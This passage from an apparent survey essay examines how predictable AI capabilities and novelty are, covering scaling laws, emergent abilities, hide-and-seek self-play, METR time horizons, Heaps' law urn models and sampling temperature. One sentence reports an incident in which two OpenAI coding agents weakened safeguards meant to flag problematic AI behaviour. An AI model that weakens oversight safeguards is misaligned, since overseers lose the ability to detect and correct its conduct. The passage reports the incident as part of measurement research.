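where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computing power would multiply the loss by 0.89, and a hundred times would multiply it by 0.79. Real measurements over several orders of magnitude lie very close to such curves, provided that the model, data and computing power grow together. The fall can't continue forever, because some of the uncertainty in any text is irreducible. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adds that scaling laws come from observation, "not from inviolable principles".

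A smooth average can be made up entirely of sudden changes. Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts, each of which a model either knows or doesn't. The smallest model knows 100 of them, and every tenfold increase in size adds another 100. The first three models score 10%, 20% and 30%, even though models learn each fact in a single step. An observer can forecast that the fourth model will score 40%, but can give only a one in seven chance that it will know any particular one of the 700 facts still missing. Even if that fact is dangerous, learning it will raise the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice.

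Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Abrupt changes can also come from tasks that succeed only if every step does. If a task has ten steps, and mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

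| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A steady improvement in accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Someone who measured single steps could have forecast this, but testing only the whole task when accuracy per step was 0.50 would probably have shown no successes in a hundred attempts.

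Ganguli and colleagues' best-known example is three-digit addition by the language model GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80% of the time. Gopher, a model from DeepMind, made a similar jump on a test of general knowledge and understanding, where guessing would score 25%. All its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%.

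In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They conclude that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matches the right one, produce sharp jumps even when the probability the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. In GPT-3's addition, for example, if an answer has three digits and errors in them are independent, 8% accuracy on whole answers corresponds to 43% per digit, and 80% to 93%. Accuracy per digit still rises a lot, but much less sharply than accuracy on whole answers.

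However, a smoother measure is not always a better one. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object to using the Brier score, where lower is better, for multiple-choice questions. Suppose one model is always certain that the first of four options is right, and another always gives each option 25%. If the right answers are evenly spread, the first model scores 1.5 and the second scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although both models ignore the question and neither has learned anything about which answer goes with it. A smooth improvement like this could come well before the ability people care about.

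Du and colleagues think abilities appear when a model's loss falls to a tipping point. They say this tipping point remains even with continuous measures, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). If they are right, a scaling law could help predict when an ability will appear, since it predicts when the loss will reach a given value. But the forecaster would first have to know the tipping point, which is hard to find before some model has passed it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the idea that better measures make every jump disappear, citing modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and some translation tasks as exceptions.

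Some jumps may reflect gaps in the data. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump if researchers plot only five models of very different sizes. With many more models, they found smooth S-shaped curves for abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and could predict these curves using only models that performed poorly. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

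### Predicting individual abilities

By 2026 researchers could forecast many individual scores fairly well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. It also predicts how often a model will solve a coding problem given several attempts. Repeated attempts can reveal a weak ability early. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

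*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network, because some abilities improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. It also worked on tasks and model families that it had not seen in training.

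*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier work found forecasts of task performance to be much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss, though accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers hold the training method fixed. An average error of two points could also include a few large misses, which might be the ones that matter.

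The evidence still counts against the strong claim that new abilities are unpredictable in general. Many are predictable once somebody has a test for them, and whether to call a steep S-shaped curve "emergent" then seems mostly a matter of taste. Abilities that nobody has thought to test are a harder problem. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. A perfect forecast of how well the model told fantasy stories would not have helped the game's makers foresee this.

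### Hide-and-seek

Open-ended systems are supposed to keep producing unlisted behaviour of this kind. The clearest experiment on how it appears during self-play comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each moment the hiders earned a point if none of them was visible and lost one otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, or episode, which gave the hiders some time to prepare. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

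Six strategies appeared in turn, each one creating a problem for the other team to solve:

| Strategy | Team | Episodes played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to jump into shelters | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" on top of boxes | Seekers | About 380 million |
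| Locking every box before building | Hiders | After surfing appeared |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth strategy to be the last, since it seemed to leave the seekers with no tools. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let agents move whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box they held moved with them.

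Box surfing was therefore difficult to foresee, but a careful reader of the code could have predicted it, because the rule that allowed it was there from the beginning. The game's designers still missed it, which suggests that having the rules may not help an overseer much if they don't know what to look for.

Watching the agents for longer would not necessarily have helped either. About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and surfing, more than twice as many as in all the training before ramp defence. An observer at 300 million episodes could reasonably have concluded that the agents would develop no new strategies. A plateau may be permanent, as it perhaps was for AdA, or temporary, and it can be hard to tell which while it lasts.

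The game's reward was a poor guide to new strategies. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the reward can stay level when both teams are improving or when both have stopped. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered a successful defence, locking every box, probably because small teams often ran out of time to do it. Baker and colleagues also considered Elo ratings, which can show that agents are beating their earlier versions, but not whether they have found a new strategy or are getting better at an old one.

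More specific measurements worked better. When the hiders began building shelters, they moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers could start, and when ramp use began, the ramps moved more during the chase. Surfing, however, raised box movement only slightly. These measurements are easiest to interpret after someone has watched what the agents do.

Whether agents reached ramp defence also depended on scale. They reached it when they learned from batches of at least 32,000 short stretches of play, but never with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller runs would have had little reason to expect ramp defence. Baker and colleagues now think the game probably has no strategies beyond the six, which is plausible, although their previous estimate of four was too low.

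### Scaling laws for playing strength

Performance in self-play can be much more regular than strategy. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Andy Jones showed in 2021 that the Elo rating of AlphaZero agents playing the board game Hex rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The rate was the same on boards of different sizes. He also found a predictable trade-off between computing power used in training and during play, so a developer could choose a target strength and plan the computing power needed to reach it.

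Neumann and Gros found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago, and expressed them as power laws. Give each player a strength γ, such that the first player's expected score is

γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂).

A player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, where γ is the player's strength. If strength grows in proportion to *C*^α, where *C* is computing power, the rating rises by 400α points with every tenfold increase in *C*. With α equal to 0.5, the rise would be 200 points, and the stronger agent's expected score against the weaker one would be 0.76.

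Elo ratings depend on who plays whom, so a regular curve might come from the choice of opponents. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros checked this by recalculating the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents. The remaining games all involved solvers (programs that compute the best move) that they had weakened to various degrees. The scaling law for network size had almost the same exponent as before.

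An observer could have used such a curve to forecast how often the next agent would beat the current one. The curve contains no information about openings, traps or other features of play. It would also have to flatten eventually in a game like Connect Four, because nobody can improve on perfect play.

The hide-and-seek results are consistent with these laws because Baker and colleagues tracked strategies, while Jones tracked strength. A system's strength could follow a smooth law even if its strategy changed abruptly, much as Lenski's populations gained fitness along similar curves through different mutations.

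Forecasts for language models are harder because their tasks are more varied. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. An observer could use this difference to forecast which abilities will grow fastest, even without a formula for how much computing power each gain requires.

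### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most widely used measure of progress across many tasks. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the original formula. If *p* is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes,

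log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α depends on how capable the model is and β on how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

Horizons can grow exponentially while success on tasks of any given length rises gradually. Suppose β is 0.6 and a model's horizon is two hours. A later model with the same β and a four-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of two-hour tasks, up from 50%.

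Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

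In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using the trend to make a forecast in January that she had decided by March was much too conservative. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, more slowly than the four-month figure, and at that pace they would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 hours, because growth might have sped up recently, and gave a 60% chance to a range of about 15 to 40. She changed her mind after a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, although that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

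The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person takes on each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An observer could therefore forecast how many times longer next year's horizon will be than this year's with more confidence than they could estimate either horizon.

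Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required only a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

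According to METR (2026), the summary's curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Someone who saw the horizon fall might wrongly infer that the model had become less reliable.

A horizon leaves out even more about individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, "about 50%" was a poor forecast of success, and someone who had seen a few attempts at the task itself could have made a much better one.

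The trend also mostly covers software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did considerably worse when people judged their work as a whole. Newsroom America reports two results that nobody could have inferred from a time horizon. METR's own staff did not find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

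Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. He estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. The ratios compare different tasks and different ways of judging success, so I would not read them as corrections to METR's figures. They do suggest that an accurate forecast about benchmarks could still greatly overestimate what a company will be able to delegate to AI.

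### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

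Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. No one could have predicted this difference from the overall average. Someone who knew the separate rates could leave most monitoring to agents and expect to redo most of the code, as long as the jobs stayed similar.

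Averages over such different jobs can rise without any change in the agents. If an imaginary team split its agents' tasks evenly between monitoring and writing this code, the average success rate would be 52%. If the team then gave them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures since March don't isolate improvement in the agents. In a September report, OpenAI also warned that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as such measures do, because it has many other bottlenecks.

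An observer could not have predicted from any of these rates how an agent would go about a task. EconoTimes also mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A measure of how often agents finish tasks without human help could count a task as a success even if the agent had disabled a safeguard while doing it.

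## Can the rate of new things be predicted?

An observer who can't predict how a system will do a task may still be able to predict how often it will do something new. In several fields, new things appear at a fairly regular rate even though nobody could have named them beforehand. In most of this research, an item counts as new if it has not appeared in the record before, even if it was easy to predict.

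### Heaps' law

A reader meets many new words in the first pages of a book and fewer later on. Heaps' law describes this slowdown. If *D* is the number of distinct items in a record of *n* items, then

*D* ∝ *n*^β, with β less than 1.

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues fitted the law to several records of human activity. The last column follows from the exponents.

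| Record | What counts as new | β | Growth in distinct items when the record is 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from Project Gutenberg | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 8 times |
| Last.fm, artists | A listener's first time hearing an artist | 0.56 | 13 times |
| Last.fm, songs | A listener's first time hearing a song | 0.68 | 23 times |
| Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 35 times |

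Most of these novelties are new to one person but not to the world. Tria and colleagues treat them as small-scale versions of what happens in biology and technology. That assumption is plausible, but these data cannot test it.

### An urn that keeps gaining colours

To explain the law, Tria and colleagues use an urn of coloured balls, where each colour represents a word, a song or an idea. The urn starts with a few balls, all of different colours. At each step:

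1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Return the ball along with ρ more balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour has never been drawn before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a colour that has never been in the urn.

Step 2 makes familiar colours more likely to come up again. Step 3 represents how one new thing makes others possible, as a new song may lead a listener to the rest of the artist's work.

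Each novelty uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so after *D* novelties the urn contains about ν*D* unseen colours. It contains about ρ*n* + (ν + 1)*D* balls in total, so the chance that the next draw is new is about

ν*D* / (ρ*n* + (ν + 1)*D*).

The long-run growth of *D* depends on which of the two numbers is larger:

- If ν is less than ρ, *D* grows as *n*^(ν/ρ), which is Heaps' law.
- If ν equals ρ, *D* grows as *n* / log *n*.
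- If ν is greater than ρ, *D* grows in proportion to *n*, so novelties never become rarer.

Step 3 is essential. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that new colours also kept arriving in Hoppe's earlier urn, but one novelty did not make another more likely. The number of distinct colours therefore grew only as the logarithm of *n*, much more slowly than under Heaps' law.

Suppose ν is 4 and ρ is 8, so ν/ρ is 0.5, and a run has produced 200 distinct colours in 10,000 draws. A run a hundred times longer should produce about ten times as many, or 2,000, while the chance that a draw produces a new colour falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. An observer can forecast this without being able to name any of the 1,800 new colours. At least 1,000 of them aren't in the urn yet, because it contains only about 800 unseen colours after 10,000 draws. It may therefore be possible to forecast how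 quickly new things will appear even if nobody can list them in advance.

### How much runs differ

The number of novelties varies between runs of the urn, even though the exponent is the same in every run. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues, 2020) shows that when ν is less than ρ, *D* divided by *n*^(ν/ρ) settles to a value that differs from run to run. An early streak of novelties adds unseen colours to the urn, which makes later novelties more likely.

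The differences between runs can be large. In a slightly altered urn, a colour drawn for the first time gains only one extra copy. If this urn starts with four colours, with ν equal to 2 and ρ equal to 4, then by their formulas a run of a million draws produces about 2,250 distinct colours on average, with a standard deviation of about 950. If each novelty had no effect on later ones, the standard deviation would be at most about 47. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the average, so the number of colours is no easier to predict in longer runs, relative to its size.

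A run that is well under way is much easier to forecast, because its own ratio has mostly settled. Someone who had seen 100,000 draws could predict the next 900,000 fairly accurately, but would know much less about a new run with the same rules.

Real systems vary in a similar way. *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* (Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,034 books, 50,000 Wikipedia articles, 7,137 LEGO sets and the proteins of 8,337 bacteria. In all four, the number of distinct components approximately followed Heaps' law, and its standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to its average.

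### Why a good fit may not last

The fit doesn't show that the urn's explanation is correct. Mazzolini and colleagues explain that drawing items at random from a fixed list of a few common items and many rare ones also produces Heaps' law. This alone gives too little variation between texts, but the variation becomes large enough if texts have different topics, each with its own common words. The two explanations then predict the same average growth, spread, and relation between past and future variety.

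They differ in the long run, because a fixed list eventually runs out. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts ranging from about 100,000 to a billion words. In that analysis, β never rose as the text got longer, and it had begun to fall in the largest texts of every language. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4, a record a hundred times longer would contain 6.3 times as many distinct items, rather than ten times as many.

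Researchers also estimate β after the fact, and the result depends on how they measure it. For books from Project Gutenberg, Mazzolini and colleagues got 0.54 by comparing books of different lengths, while Tria and colleagues had got 0.45. With 100 times as much text, an exponent of 0.54 gives about 12 times as many distinct words, and 0.45 gives about 8 times as many.

An accurate β can help forecast the total number of novelties, but it is little help in predicting when the next one will come. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025), in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, measured the gaps between novelties in records that all follow Heaps' law. An urn model fitted to the growth of distinct items also predicted the gaps for GitHub and Twitter, but very long gaps were more common in the collected books and Wikipedia pages than the model predicted. Simulating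 each book or page separately and joining the results reproduced these long gaps, which suggests that they come from combining many separate processes.

### Artificial worlds and the fossil record

A count of distinct items includes those that vanish immediately. Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics to exclude these by tracking how long components, such as genes or species, persist. Some components persist by luck, so researchers subtract the activity they would expect without adaptation.

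*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) gives two conditions for calling evolution unbounded. New components must keep arising and lasting, and either the number of components the system maintains or their average accumulated activity must keep growing.

*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that none of the artificial worlds Bedau had tested, including Tierra and Echo, reached the highest of four classes, whereas the fossil record since the Cambrian period, when animal life diversified, was strongly in that class. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* similarly describes Tierra and Avida as producing a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petering out.

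These results support the forecast that a new artificial world of this kind will probably run out of novelty, though the later world Geb was an exception and reached the highest class. Artificial worlds are hard to compare with the fossil record, because a fossil lineage and a short program are very different components, and the fossil record is a single run. The statistics also don't show whether new components build on earlier ones.

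### Forecasting the cost of technology

Another approach is to forecast the combined effect of many inventions. Solar panels have become cheaper through a long series of improvements, and an observer may be able to predict their price without predicting any of the improvements. Popper's argument that nobody can know the content of future discoveries doesn't rule out such forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the idea on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They repeatedly took a year in the past, calculated the average change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with the actual costs.

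The forecasts became much less accurate with distance, but in a regular way. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, the average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/*m*.

The first term comes from random shocks that add up over time, and the second from misjudging the trend. With *m* equal to 5, the expression is 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for 20 years, so the typical error is about nine times larger. A forecaster can use this to attach realistic probabilities to a long-range forecast. To match the size of the errors, Farmer and Lafond also had to assume that a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. Without this assumption, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones.

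They then forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. They gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their formula puts the median for 2030 at about $0.15, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. Even this wide range would be useful to someone deciding whether to build a coal plant.

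The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, because Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that a forecaster in the past could not have known to exclude. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Using a different law might not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with Wright's law, which links cost to the total amount produced so far, and finds that when one is badly wrong, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

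### Measurements on AI-driven systems

Researchers have published few measurements of the rate of novelty in AI-driven open-ended systems, and most cover only part of a system or a short period.

Several studies suggest that language models quickly run out of new ideas on their own. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model produced 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but all but about 200 were near-duplicates of earlier ones, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

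In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, which leaves at most 20 new structures per chain. Traditional random changes did not converge this way. This suggests that the model's own changes may be a weak source of variety, but the experiment had no selection and no archive, so it doesn't show how a complete system like the Darwin Gödel Machine would behave.

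Complete systems also repeat themselves. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematics and coding contests. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The records are public and contain 10,672 unique programs, so someone could fit a curve to the first half of each run and test it on the second half. This would be more informative than fitting another curve to a finished record.

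The social network Moltbook, whose users are AI agents, shows why the period of observation matters. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tracked new words and phrases there during the site's first weeks and found that, after an early burst, they kept appearing at a steady rate. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site for more than eight months and found that its early growth did not last. Weekly active agents fell from a peak of nearly 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

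In the launch period, the number of comments on the site's most popular posts followed a power law, but a different curve fitted better over the full period. Other patterns were stable. For example, posts from each month between February and August stopped attracting comments about equally quickly. An observer at launch would have had no obvious way to tell which patterns would last.

### Counts, importance and danger

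A forecast of how many new things will appear does not measure how much they will matter. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but the edits most likely to improve a program's score included changes to its overall design and efficiency.

Counting new things does not separate the harmful from the harmless. In *TerraLingua*, agents in a simulated world left written notes for one another. Some notes set out plans for sharing energy, while one contained a threat to destroy agents that collaborated without permission. Each would add one to a count of new notes.

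To forecast harm, an observer would also need to know what share of novelties is harmful. In the urn example, if one new colour in a thousand were harmful, about two of the next 1,800 would be. But the urn model can't be used to estimate that share, and in a real system it could change as the system moves into new areas.

Counting new kinds of failure would be more useful for safety. If testers recorded how many distinct kinds they had found after each thousand tests, the curve would help them estimate how many more they would find by continuing. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), nobody had yet published such a curve for any classification of language models' failures.

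## Does variety cost reliability in a single generative model?

A system that tries more new things may also fail more often. Ecoffet and colleagues described this as a tension between creativity and control. A small version of it exists in every language model, where it is easy to measure. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its text more varied and usually makes mistakes more common.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

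At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them.

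Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. The first two are equally good ways to continue, and the third is an error. If the same scores come up at each of 20 steps, the results are:

| Temperature | First good token | Second good token | Error | Chance of 20 tokens without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 49% |
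| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 7% |

Raising the temperature brings the probability of a second good token closer to that of the first, but it also makes a wrong token more likely, and small error rates add up quickly over a long text.

Engineers can reduce this loss of reliability by excluding improbable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%, and drops the rest. At temperature 1, the two good tokens together have 96.5% of the probability, so a 90% level removes the error and leaves the odds between the good tokens at 73 to 27. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens that have at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. A fraction of 0.1 also removes the error at temperature 1, because the error is 5% as probable as the top token. At temperature 2, both methods keep the error at these settings.

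Both methods filter tokens by probability, which is only a rough guide to correctness. They would remove the token with a score of 0 even if it were an unusual but excellent word. They also can't help when a model gives its highest score to a mistake.

### Whether a higher temperature makes a model more creative

Introductions to language models often describe temperature as a control for creativity. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025), for example, describes high-temperature responses as more "creative, unpredictable, and even a little playful". Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this idea on stories in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). Higher temperatures were weakly associated with novelty and more strongly with incoherence, but were not associated with how typical the stories were of their kind.

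Later measurements on newer models also suggest that randomness alone adds little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their representations in another model, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. At temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When they raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p, near-duplicates became less common, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

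### How uniform the models are

Jiang and colleagues found that different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. If this is typical, asking several models for ideas may add less variety than people expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures are hard to interpret without a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas to the same request and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with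 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some real uniformity, but less than the original comparison suggests.

The metaphors about time illustrate this uniformity. In Jiang and colleagues' plot, the answers form two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers. It found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, along with many rare alternatives. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

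Neither study shows that people would be more varied. The river is a very old metaphor for time, so models that favour it may accurately reflect human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey of people but suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

For some requests, variety can be judged without comparing the model to humans, because the request itself determines how varied the answers should be. According to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 answers Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, while a fair choice from Monday to Friday would give each day 20%. Here the lack of variety is a failure of reliability, even though each answer is valid.

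### How training reduces variety

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They then train it on examples of good answers, and usually on people's preferences between answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on these preferences reduces variety because people favour text that feels familiar. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, and found that people tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability.

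In their account, the reward that a model learns to seek is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy then gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

*p*_base(*y*)^γ × exp(quality(*y*) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as sampling at temperature 1/γ. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Two equally good answers with odds of 73 to 27 would then have odds of 88 to 12. A user could restore the original odds by sampling at temperature 2, but this would also make bad answers more likely relative to good ones.

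Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in poems written by Tulu 3, an open model family. Their diversity score, 100% minus the average similarity between poems, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. The bias towards familiar text may explain the later fall, but it can't explain the whole loss.

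### Recovering variety by prompting

Much of the lost variety seems recoverable. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, using a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The researchers reason that a model tends to give the most typical joke when asked for one, but a typical spread of jokes when asked for a distribution.

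In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised the diversity score to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. It also balanced variety and quality better than ordinary prompts did at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. The simplest version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, where more elaborate versions improved it. On 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", the method produced a wider range of right answers, and nearly all its answers were still correct. These questions were easy, so they show only that variety need not reduce accuracy when the model already knows the answers.

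The probabilities may not be the essential part of verbalized sampling. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, asking for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. For stories, asking for five made almost no difference, but verbalized sampling helped. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when it was asked for all the answers and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

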